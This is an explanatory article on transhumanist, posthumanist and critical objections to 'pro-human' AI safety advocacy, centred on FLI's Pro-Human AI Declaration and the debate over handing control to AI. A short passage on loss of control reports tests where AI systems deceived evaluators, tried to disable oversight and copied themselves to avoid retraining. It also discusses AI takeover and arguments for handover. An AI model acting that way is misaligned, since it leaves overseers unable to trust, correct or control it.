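# Ideological Critiques of "Pro-Human" AI Safety Advocacy: Transhumanist, Posthumanist and Critical-Scholarship Objections

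## What "pro-human" AI advocacy is and who objects to it

Since 2025, many AI safety campaigners have adopted the label "pro-human" for the view that AI should serve humans, stay under human control and not replace them. AI safety is the older and broader effort, part research field and part political movement, to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, did the most to spread the label. Opposition has come from several camps, which disagree with each other about as much as with FLI. Some critics think "pro-human" leaves out beings who matter, such as enhanced people, animals and perhaps AI systems. Some humanities scholars distrust the word "human" itself. Other critics argue that AI safety was never pro-human.

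### From a statement to a movement

FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the same day as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. FLI's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines it a little more broadly, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The announcement went out with the statement, though the institute's website gives it a later date.

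That announcement also contains an early use of the label, in Hardin's claim that AI tools could fuel a "pro-human AI renaissance". There, "pro-human" described controllable technology that helps to cure diseases and did not yet name a movement. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that the heads of the leading AI companies had not signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI were all missing.

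*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how FLI then set about producing something longer. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, invited union, church and political figures to a meeting in New Orleans, after a trial run in Manhattan. About 90 people came, and none knew who else would be there until they entered the room. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's work on futures, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate interests tended to take over such gatherings. In 2017, by contrast, Altman and Musk had both endorsed the 23 principles for AI research that came out of FLI's Asilomar conference.

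Nguyen puts the New Orleans meeting in early January 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) bears the dates 26 to 28 January. According to NBC News in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, several drafting sessions came before the meeting, and the drafters finished the text after the larger group had ratified it. Each item won the approval of at least 94% of attendees, but FLI chose the guests, which makes the figure less striking.

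FLI released the Declaration on 4 March 2026, along with a poll showing broad public support. More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration, and its endorsers ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, to the American Federation of Teachers. In the press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), "pro-human" had become the name of a movement, which FLI's chief executive Anthony Aguirre called "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace people. FLI put up to $8 million into an advertising campaign in five states. The campaigning group Ekō sought a million signatures through its *Pro Human Declaration* appeal.

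The Pro-Human AI Coalition followed, bringing together more than 50 organisations on four continents. Its founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty also sits on the steering committee. The members coordinate policy, test campaign messages, look for allies among countries other than the United States and China, and want to design what they call a pro-human AI "stack", the layers of technology on which AI services run. The coalition complains that a handful of corporations decide how AI works, who owns people's data and who captures the value; extinction is not its main concern. The "pro-human" label therefore now covers worries about rogue machines, jobs, children and monopoly. This breadth is a good part of its appeal, but it also means that two critics of "pro-human" advocacy may be objecting to quite different things.

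### What the Declaration contains

Under a short preamble stand 33 principles in five groups.

| Heading | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | an off-switch for powerful systems; no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | no AI monopolies; no government bailouts; democratic support for major transitions |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | safety tests for chatbots before release, as for drugs; labels on AI-generated content |
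| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | no AI personhood; control over one's own data |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

The signers agree with "the spirit" of these principles, so each of them may still disagree with a particular line. Much of the list is consumer protection and competition policy, and the ideological critics have few objections to it. They focus on three passages.

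One is in the preamble, where FLI describes a race to replace humans as creators, carers and workers, then adds, "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." This sentence conflates altering humanity with replacing it. Someone who hopes gene therapy will triple the human lifespan wants to alter humanity but may dread its replacement. FLI signed the preamble in its own name, and none of the 33 principles forbids human enhancement, so the offence comes more from the framing than from any demand. But Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, used similar framing in Hardin's press release, where he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

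The principle on AI personhood has two parts. The first, that "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood", applies to lawmakers and courts. The second, that such systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood", applies to engineers. The second part would be unnecessary if no machine could ever deserve personhood, so the principle as worded does not rest on a claim that AI can have no moral standing.

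The Declaration repeats the October demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably". The October statement said "will be done" instead of "can be done". The newer wording is slightly weaker, because scientists could agree that superintelligence can be developed safely while doubting that any actual company will do it that way. Both versions make the prohibition conditional. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the October statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Some critics object to the delay itself, while others object to its purpose.

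### Transhumanism, posthumanism and successionism

Writers on AI often conflate transhumanism, posthumanism and successionism. Transhumanism is a view about what people may do to themselves, posthumanism is a critique of the concept of "the human", and successionism is a view about who should inherit the world.

Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed the present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* gives the examples of indefinitely long lives and new senses such as echolocation. Transhumanists use the word *posthuman* for a being descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond any present human's. Most of the view's appeal to its holders comes from the freedom to choose. The essay *Transhumanism and AI*, written from inside the movement, presents free choice as a central principle of its "technoprogressive"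 wing, which does not want to push enhancement on anyone or see the unenhanced left behind.

Transhumanists disagree about AI. *Transhumanism and AI* sorts them into five camps. Ben Goertzel, who heads the transhumanist association Humanity+, is in the camp that thinks the risk of extinction is low or absent. At the other end, the essay places people who want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both helped found the study of AI risk. A transhumanist may therefore support FLI's prohibition and still resent its preamble.

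Posthumanism is a tradition in the humanities that questions the idea that humans are a fixed, separate and superior category. Despite the name, it is not the wish to become posthuman. Posthumanists often oppose transhumanism because it seeks to perfect individuals' reason and self-mastery, which preserves the ideal of the human that posthumanists question.

Successionists think that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, a view that doesn't require enhancing humans. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a symposium that the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on building a "Worthy Successor" that people would want to replace them. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that most people present disagreed. Truthdig's *Team Human vs.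 Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and error), as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres uses a wider term, *pro-extinctionism*, for views that welcome or accept the replacement of biological humans, whether by AI or by transformed humans. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complained that journalists who write only about successionists miss the larger group of people who reject a takeover by machines built from scratch but want posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves to run the world. Those people would mostly reject the label "pro-extinctionist", and whether it fits depends on what one means by "human".

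### Three meanings of "human"

In its plainest sense, "humanity" means the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Most readers of the Declaration will understand it this way, and most of its principles, such as those on children, jobs or off-switches, don't need a subtler definition. Humanity in this sense is gone if the species dies out, even if what comes afterwards is splendid.

Other writers use "humanity" for minds that carry on human values, whatever they are made of. Torres quotes Amodei on the possibility of human minds running as software, which "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". This assumes that humanity can exist without human bodies. On this definition, an enhanced descendant or a digital copy of a person would count as one of us, and a future full of them would be a human success. But an AI with no human ancestor might also hold the right values, and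 if shared values are what matters, it is unclear why descent should matter at all. A reader replying to the forum series *Alignment and Succession* pressed this point, arguing that once someone has said what determines value, replacing humans might turn out to be best by that standard. The reader thought it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now.

The word can also mean an ideal, the rational, self-governing individual of Renaissance and Enlightenment thought. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), called that ideal "heavily gendered and racialized". It excluded many members of the species. States kept women out of politics on the ground that they were less rational than men, and colonial powers enslaved or dispossessed peoples they did not regard as fully human. Vallor still concludes that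 we need a better humanism, one that treats human value as bound up with that of other living things. Posthumanists go further and distrust the category "human" itself.

The meaning of "humans should stay in charge" depends on which sense of "human" is intended. In the biological sense, it means that members of our species should hold the off-switch. Someone who cares about the continuity of values could let an uploaded person hold it. A critic of the humanist ideal will ask which humans are meant and who has been in charge until now.

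### Who objects

Transhumanists object to the word "altering" in the preamble because they want any pro-human future to have room for people who choose to change themselves. Those who expect superintelligence to bring cures and longer lives also object to delaying it.

Defenders of animals and of possible artificial minds accuse pro-human advocacy of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Google's co-founder Larry Page once accused Musk of the same thing for favouring humanity over future digital intelligences. Page was defending AI succession, however, and a person can think that a conscious AI would deserve protection without wanting it to take humanity's place.

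Posthumanist scholars ask who has counted as human, and what a campaign takes on board when it makes that word its banner.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object on different grounds. They argue that a family of ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL, underlies both the building of AI and AI safety. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres wrote that the ultimate aims of the field "as traditionally conceived" are "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres has also published a "Pro-Human Manifesto", so FLI and one of the AI safety movement's fiercest critics now use the same label for their programmes.

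Some on the left also object to FLI's alliances with the right. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, charged that technology industrialists use warnings of an AI apocalypse to conceal reactionary aims. Wallens's targets include the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but FLI kept their industry out of New Orleans. Applying the charge to the Declaration would therefore require further argument.

AI enthusiasts also want the "pro-human" label. *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, an advocacy post, applies that label to societies that adopted new tools such as the printing press and antibiotics and governed them wisely.

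No redraft of the Declaration could satisfy everyone on this list. If FLI struck "altering" from the preamble and added a line welcoming people who choose to enhance themselves, transhumanists would get much of what they ask for, but Torres would have more reason to think the campaign protects a posthuman project. If FLI instead dropped the word "until" and asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence, it would partly answer Torres, but people who expect superintelligence to cure ageing would blame the ban for deaths that could have been prevented.

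## The case for keeping humans in charge

A year before the Declaration, FLI's chief executive Anthony Aguirre (2025) set out the secular case at length in *Keep the Future Human*. He does not object to most AI, but he wants governments to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Software with only one or two of these properties can remain a tool, but a system with all three could replace a person entirely. Aguirre's main remedy is a cap on computing power. His example limits companies to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. He expects AI below the cap to keep helping doctors, scientists and teachers.

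Pro-human advocates give four main reasons for keeping humans in charge. Nobody has consented to replacement, people may never regain control once they lose it, people are entitled to favour their own kind, and a divided public can at least agree that humans matter. Someone can reject any one of these reasons and still accept the others.

### Nobody has consented

Aguirre calls superhuman AI a "replacement species". He grants that it might treat people well, but "the future would belong to it, not us". His argument about consent runs roughly as follows:

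1. Superintelligence would probably end human control over the future.
2. Nobody may impose so large and permanent a change on people without their agreement.
3. People have not agreed to it.

On this argument, nobody may build superintelligence yet. Aguirre thinks humanity as a whole should make the decision deliberately, but a few companies are now making it by default as they race each other. He calls the exclusion of nearly everyone else "deeply wrong" and urges those excluded to demand a say. He thinks governments should be concerned too, because if humanity loses control to AI, the US government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. In his view, AI companies are therefore taking part, intentionally or not, in "the potential overthrow of world governments, including their own".

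The second premise is hard to make precise. If agreement had to be unanimous, one person could block superintelligence forever, and if a majority were enough, people who want AI to rule could overrule those who don't. Future generations can't vote at all. Aguirre asks for "a meaningful global dialogue" and strong safety guarantees, which is vaguer than consent. Much of this vagueness doesn't weaken the argument, because a race between a handful of firms would fail almost any standard of consent. But the argument is about procedure, so this particular objection would no longer apply if humanity agreed, after proper debate, to let AI take over.

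### Control may not come back

Aguirre describes two ways people could lose control. An AI might take it, because a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People might also give it away. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI aides to make faster and better decisions. The executive gets an aide too, and its advice is good so often that the executive's role gradually shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Each company delegates because its rivals do, without malice or carelessness, and by the end people can't turn the systems off, just as they can't turn off the internet.

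Aguirre thinks controlling a superintelligence is close to impossible in principle. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern is too slow and simple for that to mean anything. He extends the comparison to the AI companies' plan of using each generation of AI to align the next (to make it pursue the goals people intend). The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the fern's fate still depends on how much the people running General Motors happen to care about ferns.

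Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller needs, roughly, at least as many possible responses as there are disturbances to correct. He says the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. He hopes someone might build a system with provable safety properties.

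Ashby's law proves less than Aguirre needs, because it applies only to the outcomes that the controller wants to hold steady. A passenger can decide where a taxi goes without matching the driver's every movement, provided that the driver cooperates. Whether a superintelligence would cooperate depends on its goals, which the law doesn't address. Aguirre has better evidence from tests in which existing AI systems deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. The systems were weak and the settings contrived, but the results show that cooperation can't be taken for granted.

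Even a modest chance of permanently losing control of superintelligence can justify waiting to build it, if a civilisation that waits can still build it later. Waiting might not keep that option open, since a rival country could go ahead in the meantime. Aguirre accepts that no competitor in such a race can easily stop alone, so he wants international agreements, which governments could verify through the few companies that make specialised AI chips.

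### Taking humanity's side

The two previous arguments would apply to any species about to build its successor, but the argument from partiality rests on humans' attachment to one another. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026), an essay that first appeared in the magazine *Compact*, begins with a parent who treasures a daughter's smile more than a stranger's. The parent can do so without hating the stranger or thinking that the daughter matters more objectively. In the essay's words, "Human life is situated and embodied, and so are our obligations and loves." If people may favour their families, the argument goes, then humans may favour humanity, to which they are also bound by birth, dependence and a shared way of life.

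The essay criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. According to Pirate Wires, effective altruists see preferring one's own as an evolutionary defect. That is a hostile description. Many effective altruists accept special duties to their families and try to be impartial only with the money and time they give away. A harder question is whether favoring our own species is more like favoring our family, which we admire, or favoring our race, which we condemn.

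The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality to humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. Williams thought the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it, and humans are neither cosmically important nor unimportant. His defence therefore doesn't rely on the belief that critics often attribute to this partiality, that humans are more important to the universe than other creatures are. Things matter to someone, and the people asking what matters are humans with human concerns.

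Williams argued that we usually treat "it's a human being" as a reason to help by itself, not as shorthand for some further quality, such as rationality, which a newborn or a person with severe dementia may lack. He thought racism was different because hardly anyone accepts "he's white" as a reason by itself, so racists add false claims about intelligence or character.

In Williams's most famous example, benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens have studied us closely and concluded that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans have gone. Someone who believes in judging the matter impartially may have to consider helping them. Williams thought the proper question would then be whose side you are on, and that a human could resist the aliens without first proving their calculation wrong. With a wise and kindly AI in place of the aliens, the example closely resembles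 the dispute that broke out among AI safety advocates in 2026.

Partiality has limits, however. A parent may feed their own child first but may not rob another child to do it. Loyalty to humans could likewise justify putting them first when interests conflict, but not cruelty to other beings, and Williams himself thought that people should care about animal suffering. His contrast with racism is also weaker than it looks, because some racists treat race as a matter of plain loyalty and offer no further reason, and nationalists have asked dissenters "whose side are you on?" in many wars. Anyone who accuses pro-human campaigners of speciesism will raise this objection.

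Loyalty to humanity also does not settle who should be in charge. Someone who cared only about humans might still hand control to an AI if they believed it would look after people better than people look after themselves, much as a family puts an ill relative in a surgeon's care. To explain why humans should keep control in that case, pro-human advocates have to rely on consent and irreversibility, or add that running our own affairs is part of a good human life.

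### What secular and religious advocates agree on

People disagree about whether someone matters because they can reason, because they can suffer, or because God made them. But nearly everyone who holds one of these theories thinks living human beings matter, so a campaign can ask for their protection without choosing a theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle what to do and leave the deepest reasons open. Because laws and treaties need broad support, campaigners have a practical reason to prefer "human" to a word like "sentient".

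FLI's polling on the Declaration's principles fits this account. Hardin reported that 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", which was the most popular item. That statement is easy to agree with and doesn't mention any downside. People would probably agree less about borderline cases of who counts as human, such as a digital copy of a dead person.

The religious advocates have a firmer view of what a human being is. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended its presentation at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. According to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), Christianity's most original contribution to the discussion is the "conviction that human beings always transcend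 the sum of their achievements". In this view, they also transcend their data profiles and any technical simulation, because they are called to a full life found in relationships and in giving themselves to others.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies gave a more secular version of this argument when he endorsed the Declaration. He wanted AI to serve the family, the American worker and the common good. In his short statement, he treated people as members of families and communities and did not appeal to God or the soul.

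Aguirre calls human intelligence special but "by no means a limit". He says people are so effective, and so unlike current software, because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Engineers are now trying to combine the same properties in machines, so if human worth depended on them, it would be in danger as soon as the engineers succeeded. Aguirre's case therefore depends less on human uniqueness than on who would lose out and who has the right to decide. He even warns that people might create digital beings that can suffer, since no reliable theory of consciousness rules it out.

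On the religious view, a machine that outperformed people at everything would not diminish their dignity, because dignity never depended on performance. Some of this view appeared at the New Orleans meeting that produced the Declaration. *Keep the Future Human*, Marianna Richardson's account of the meeting (not Aguirre's essay of the same title), reports that participants traced personhood to vulnerability, interdependence and love as well as to reason. They regarded dignity as inherent, but thought that people's sense of their own worth could be eroded, especially by chatbots that mimic intimacy. They also saw churches and other religious communities as essential partners because people already trust them, though many of these communities feel unprepared for AI.

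The participants added that AI cannot replicate human relational, imaginative and moral capacities. This is a riskier basis for human worth than inherent dignity, because it depends on a prediction about technology. If an AI one day showed those capacities, anyone who had based human worth on them would have to reconsider, while a Catholic who believes in inherent dignity would not.

For now, both groups can support the same prohibition. They might disagree if scientists found a safe method and the public approved, which would meet or nearly meet Aguirre's conditions. A believer could still object that human dignity doesn't come from voters and that they have no right to give it away.

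### Humanists against effective altruists

Effective altruists have supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Many of them think the well-being of any creature that can feel deserves equal weight, and they would include an AI if it could feel. In 2026, several writers who also fear AI catastrophe began to treat this willingness to include AI as a danger in itself.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, no matter whose it is. Suppose that a future full of happy AIs would contain a million times as much well-being as the best human future. A gamble with a one in a thousand chance of that AI future, and otherwise extinction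 with nothing afterwards, would have a thousand times the expected value of guaranteeing the best human future. A utilitarian can answer that the million is a guess and that a patient civilisation might get both futures. But utilitarianism itself gives human survival no special protection.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argued in November that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to their machines. Williams concluded that humanists should lead instead. The two charges against the movement need different evidence. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and a charity that hopes for a share has a motive to go easy on the company. That could explain timidity about Anthropic, but not why anyone would sincerely want an AI to govern.

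In a post on 5 December, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) defined "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide our species' future. Williams called the view mainstream among effective altruists and cited an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. Amodei had just denied that he or Anthropic supports handover. Williams thought it reasonable to infer the opposite from Amodei's own writing, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Those statements are good evidence of what those leaders believe, but weaker evidence of what Amodei believes.

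Some writers openly argue against keeping humans in charge. Scott Alexander, a blogger long sympathetic to effective altruism, published a post called "Against Against Handover". Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recounted a thought experiment from it with dismay. If a superintelligence were as wise and kind as a god, people would need to give it only one instruction, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Human corrections to such an AI would probably only add mistakes. But Aguirre doubts that anyone could know they had built one, and Alexander's example assumes that they do know.

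Zhou's own unease goes beyond safety. Zhou describes a friend who spent a couple of days prompting Anthropic's model Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, and set a world record in a game he had never speedrun. The record is real and nobody was harmed, but Zhou felt the same unease about it as about Alexander's prompt and a 2023 Anthropic slide that envisaged a "utopia ruled by God in a box". A humanist can worry that people will have less and less to do that matters, even if the AI is perfectly kind.

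The memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* gives some reason to doubt that effective altruists are eager to hand control to AI. It argues that they should take on the task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, though it was not written as a reply to Williams. The neglected problems it lists include the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power among humans. Someone who wanted AI to take charge as soon as possible would have less reason to work on the second problem. A humanist who hopes to prevent AGI may still object that the memo plans for its arrival.

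Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but thinks that most of its opponents have no workable alternative. He says the other proposals he has seen for a world with superintelligence either involve something worse or would soon fail. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He says most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. If he is right, a company can't honestly reject handover and keep building towards superintelligence unless it finds a solution that nobody has yet described.

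This also makes Teslo's estimate hard to interpret, because a person can support handover now, in a century or only under conditions that may never hold. Even Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, says that humanity may eventually choose to build AI systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". Under a loose enough definition, he is also open to handover, provided that humanity as a whole makes the choice and first learns how to do it safely.

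## The transhumanist objection: human enhancement and the cost of delay

Transhumanists object to pro-human advocacy because of the word "altering" in FLI's preamble and because it would delay superintelligence, though many people hold only one of these objections. The first concerns human enhancement and is mostly about rights. The second depends on probabilities, and some of the best-known transhumanists reject it.

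### The right to change oneself

Transhumanists call the right to modify one's own body *morphological freedom*. Anders Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), which began as a talk in Berlin in 2001, is a classic defence of it. Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked for many years at Oxford, derives the right from others that most liberals already accept:

1. People have a right to live and to seek happiness.
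2. They disagree about what happiness is, so they need the freedom to pursue it in their own ways.
3. That freedom is worth little to someone whose body other people control, so it implies a right to one's own body.
4. Some people's happiness depends on changing their bodies, with hair dye, antibiotics or surgery, so the right to one's body includes a right to modify it.

Sandberg extends the argument to the brain, since thinking depends on it. He describes morphological freedom as a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help. For example, if he wants green skin, others may not stop him but don't have to pay for it.

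Morphological freedom also includes the right not to be changed by force. Sandberg imagines a health official who notices that disabled people cost the state money and that new treatments could cure them. Many would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and identities around their disability. Morphological freedom protects both groups. Sandberg thinks a ban on compulsory treatment alone would be weaker than this wider right, because people support such bans out of fear of new technology, and the fear fades as the technology becomes familiar. People who want to use the technology themselves have a lasting reason to defend the wider right.

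The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic engineering, describes Sandberg's idea as "absolute ownership of one's body". This is close to his view. He accepts that people have obligations to each other, but says these may never override the right.

A negative right also does little about competition. If most students take a drug that improves concentration, a student who uses their legal right to refuse it may fail the exam. Sandberg expects prices to fall quickly and some people always to refuse. This addresses the cost of the drug but not the pressure to take it. AI could make that pressure much worse. *Transhumanism and AI* criticises proposals to enhance workers to compete with machines, or to merge people with AI to keep them from becoming obsolete. Both proposals conflict with free choice, because people who declined would fall behind. A slower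 AI race could therefore protect morphological freedom by giving people more time to decide what they want.

Sandberg confines his argument to informed, consenting adults. Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) goes further and says parents should normally be able to choose enhancements for their future children. Bostrom was writing against bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature. He thinks they have two main fears about posthumans.

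Some fear that becoming posthuman would degrade us. The bioethicist Leon Kass wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that turning him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom replies that our given nature includes cancer, dementia and a capacity for genocide, so we have no reason to keep something just because it is natural.

The other fear is that enhancement would lead to violence. The legal scholar George Annas and two co-authors wanted to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity, because posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary people, or ordinary people might strike first. Bostrom thinks a continuum of enhancements is more likely than two hostile species. He also points out that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but in a well-organised society they don't.

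Bostrom then separates two meanings of dignity. The first is moral status, a right to a basic level of respect. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worried that if people stopped treating this status as unique to humans, some humans might lose it. Bostrom answers that some people can gain it without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people. The second meaning is excellence or nobility, which people have in very different amounts, and posthumans might have more of it than we do. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, a reply to a later essay, complains that Bostrom borrowed an account of this second kind from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but ignored Kolnai's warnings about the sort of world Bostrom hoped for.

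Bostrom's answer to the fear of violence works best for modest enhancements. Tall people obey the law partly because the police can stop them, but nobody could stop a being powerful enough to take over the planet. Bostrom recognised this problem and wrote that the creator of such a being would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and that an AI programmer should have to "make a strong case" that launching a superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. He thus put the burden of proof on the people building superintelligence in one of the best-known defences of posthumans, more than twenty years before the Declaration.

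### What the Declaration rules out

The 33 principles do not forbid any human enhancement, and some would help people who want it. Under one, designers should make AI systems that "empower, rather than enfeeble" their users. Another would stop AI from exploiting data about users' mental states, a protection that would matter a great deal to someone with a brain implant. The preamble also calls for AI tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential".

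The Future of Life Institute probably used "altering" to mean the fusion of people with AI, more than gene therapy or longer lives. The text links to "The Merge", a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman argued that merging with machines was probably humanity's best hope. But a reader who doesn't follow the link sees only the word "altering", which covers all three.

The transhumanist complaint therefore rests on the preamble and on remarks by supporters such as Michael Toscano. The preamble has no legal force, but it identifies its supporters' opponents. If the coalition grew powerful, members who dislike enhancement might ask for restrictions that the Declaration doesn't contain.

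FLI could easily test this suspicion by adding "without their consent" to the sentence about altering humanity. If its allies refused to accept those words, transhumanists would have better evidence against the coalition than the current text provides. The added words would not settle whether parents may choose an embryo's genes, because an embryo can't consent. Someone could accept all of Sandberg's argument about adults and still reject Bostrom's view of parents' rights.

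### What a year of waiting costs

The philosopher Max More, who founded the transhumanist movement Extropianism in the late 1980s, thinks advocates of caution overlook the risk of delay. Everyone now alive will die, most of them from ageing, unless medicine improves enormously. If advanced AI could bring about that improvement, blocking it also kills people. Under More's "proactionary principle", people should be presumed free to innovate, and precautions should then be judged by whether they are reasonable.

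About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that advanced AI would end all these deaths, and that waiting a year to build it would lower the chance that it kills everyone. For people now alive, the delay would save lives on average only if it lowered that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

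| Assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 0.75 |
| AI would end only the 70% of deaths that come from age-related disease | 0.53 |
| AI would end all deaths, but launching it now carries a 20% risk of extinction | 0.60 |
| AI would give each person ten more years of life | 0.15 |
| AI would end all deaths, and counting future people brings the number at stake to 800 billion | 0.0075 |

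The break-even figure is lower when launching is dangerous because people who die during the year of waiting would have lived only if the launch had gone well. With a 20% risk of extinction, the launch has an 80% chance of going well, so the figure is 80% of 0.75, or 0.60.

The estimate for ten extra years counts years of life instead of deaths. With a year's delay, 60 million people would each lose ten years, or 600 million years in all. With extinction, 8 billion people would each lose about 50 years (the 40 they have left on average plus the extra ten), or 400 billion years in all. The delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.15 percentage points to make up for the years lost.

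Even "all deaths" overstates the harm of FLI's proposal, because FLI wants to stop superintelligence, not medical AI. The relevant deaths are those that superintelligence would prevent and weaker AI would not. More himself has become cautious about how soon AI will help. Giulio Prisco, in *A conversation with Max More*, reports that More doubts current AI architectures will soon solve ageing and expects regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technology. If drug trials and regulators determine how soon cures arrive, delaying superintelligence by a year might delay the cures by much less.

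The answer depends most on whether future generations count. On a *person-affecting* view, what matters is how a choice affects people who already exist, so extinction is bad because 8 billion people die. On an *impersonal* view, it is also bad because it prevents all later lives. Someone who takes the impersonal view can accept every fact in More's argument and still want to wait for decades, because even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh the deaths during the delay.

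None of these calculations show how much a year of waiting would lower the risk. Careful safety research might lower it by several percentage points in that time, but the risk might rise if the most cautious company stopped and its rivals caught up.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but the disease will be fatal without it. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe.

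His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years, because healthy young people rarely die. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

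Few people value their lives this way. As Bostrom notes, hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He therefore adds versions in which extra years gradually lose value, and others in which people care less about the distant future. Both usually favour longer delays, though seldom very long ones.

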